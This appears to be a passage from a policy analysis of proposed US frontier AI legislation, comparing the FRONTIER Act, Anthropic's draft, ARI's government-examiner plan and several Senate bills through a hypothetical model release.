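The Secretary would also have to decide whether the risk was large enough. With a 40% chance that the model is over the threshold, and a 1% chance of an attack if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 250. The bill covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. Larkfield would surely argue that one in 250 isn't material. Given the earlier costs, that risk plainly justifies a block, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to make that calculation.

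### Persuading a judge first

Anthropic's draft would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

If officials had Fenwick's evidence on day 10, they would have 11 days to prepare a case, find experts who could testify and persuade a judge. If they weren't ready by day 21, Larkfield could launch. If the ordinary rules applied, the judge might grant a temporary restraining order on day 20, and with one extension it could last until day 48. The government would then need to win a fuller hearing to keep the model off the market.

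The judge's standard of proof would probably decide the case. With a 40% chance that Larkfield 3 was over the threshold, the government would lose if it had to prove that this was more likely than not, but it might win if it only had to prove that the risk was real and serious. "Imminent catastrophic risk" could support either reading, so whoever writes the final text should say which they mean.

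There is a good argument for starting with a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody independent might look at the evidence until two months after the order, whereas courts can move fast when they must. Federal judges also have their jobs for life, so they have no reason to fear a president who wants a company punished. Anthropic experienced that danger in its dispute with the Defense Department.

Still, the draft would make the public bear the risk of delay. Officials who were unsure, slow or short of experts would lose by default, and winning later wouldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. The draft also keeps the FRONTIER Act's most serious weakness under a captured government, which is that a judge can't rule on a case officials never bring. Without licensed evaluators, the judge might have to choose between Larkfield's experts and Osier's with no neutral test to compare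 them with.

Anthropic, like every developer, would benefit from a rule that lets a release go ahead while the evidence is disputed, but its argument about political abuse could still be right. Congress could address most of that concern by letting the Secretary hold a release for a few weeks and requiring a judge's approval to extend the hold.

### Should the government run the tests?

ARI would have government examiners, instead of private verifiers, test each developer's models and inspect its practices from the start. The examiners would judge both whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no private market for this work exists yet, so the government has to do it first. The government could later hand some of the work to private firms it had approved.

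The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers then have a year to comply, starting when the first IVO with room for a client is licensed. Even if that happened on the day the rules were due, a developer could have about 18 months after the bill became law before it had to comply. If no suitable IVO got a licence, the duty would never begin.

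With government examiners, developers would no longer hire their own checkers, but a president could control the examiners more easily, as the White House has shown with its orders to the Commerce Department's testing centre. A private IVO doesn't take such orders, although it might fear losing its licence. ARI's plan also needs far more money than the centre's $15 million, and its rule that standards can never be lowered would make it hard to correct a standard that proved too strict.

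Senate negotiators have been arguing over the same question. Klobuchar wants any deal to make developers work with government experts who verify and test their models. The draft would also create a *duty of care*, an obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might be able to ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable precautions. This power would put more of the burden of proof on Larkfield than the FRONTIER Act does, and give it a reason to run a longer trial.

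Other senators would give the testing to agencies outside the Commerce Department:

- Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more.
- Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed in July 2026 that developers give the NSA a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, at least 21 days before release. His bill would also set up a risk board at NIST, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

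With three weeks to go, Larkfield would have to hand over its model today under Warner's rule. The minimum fine for not doing so is $100,000 a day, or about $18 million over six months. A company with billions in revenue might simply pay it. The NSA could test a model's hacking skills well, but it would need help with biology. It may also want to use the models it examines.

Senate Democrats have also proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board. A board would be harder to capture than a single Secretary if its members served fixed terms and the president couldn't dismiss them, but the Supreme Court has made protection from dismissal difficult to guarantee.

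Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles in October. They include mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

Industry has objected to the cost of being checked. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to ArcaMax. Obernolte responds that the heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. That limits the cost, but a company with $4 billion in revenue could build a model as dangerous as Larkfield 3 without needing an IVO. The Under Secretary can raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but can't lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress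 would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### One federal decision or many?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The June draft had a broader ban on state rules about AI development, but it would have expired after three years, as the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. The July bill's narrower ban has no end date.

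*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law has to override state laws because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. ARI and more than a dozen other groups disagreed in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). They want Congress to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and they want the government to write binding standards instead of leaving that to companies.

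Uniform rules would save developers trouble, since they release the same model in every state. But they make it more important that the federal adjudicator does its job. If a Commerce Secretary ignored Fenwick's referral, state officials could enforce the federal duties but little else. Congress could reduce that danger by letting a state attorney general demand a written answer to a referral, and by suspending the ban on state rules if the federal office had no one to run it.

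### What happens in January?

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed expires then. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and the committees start over.

The FRONTIER Act is still pending in the House, and Trahan's revisions could go into a new version. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the July text as "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong emergency power attached. The revisions would make that description fit the bill less well.

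The Senate talks had stalled by late September. Cruz says that any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Congress would then have a few weeks to agree on who runs the tests and pass a bill through both chambers.

A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill that Warner tried to get through the Senate, but he promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Hawley's bill went to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

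Cantwell's principles and ARI's framework aren't bills, so they don't expire, but they still have to be turned into law. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".
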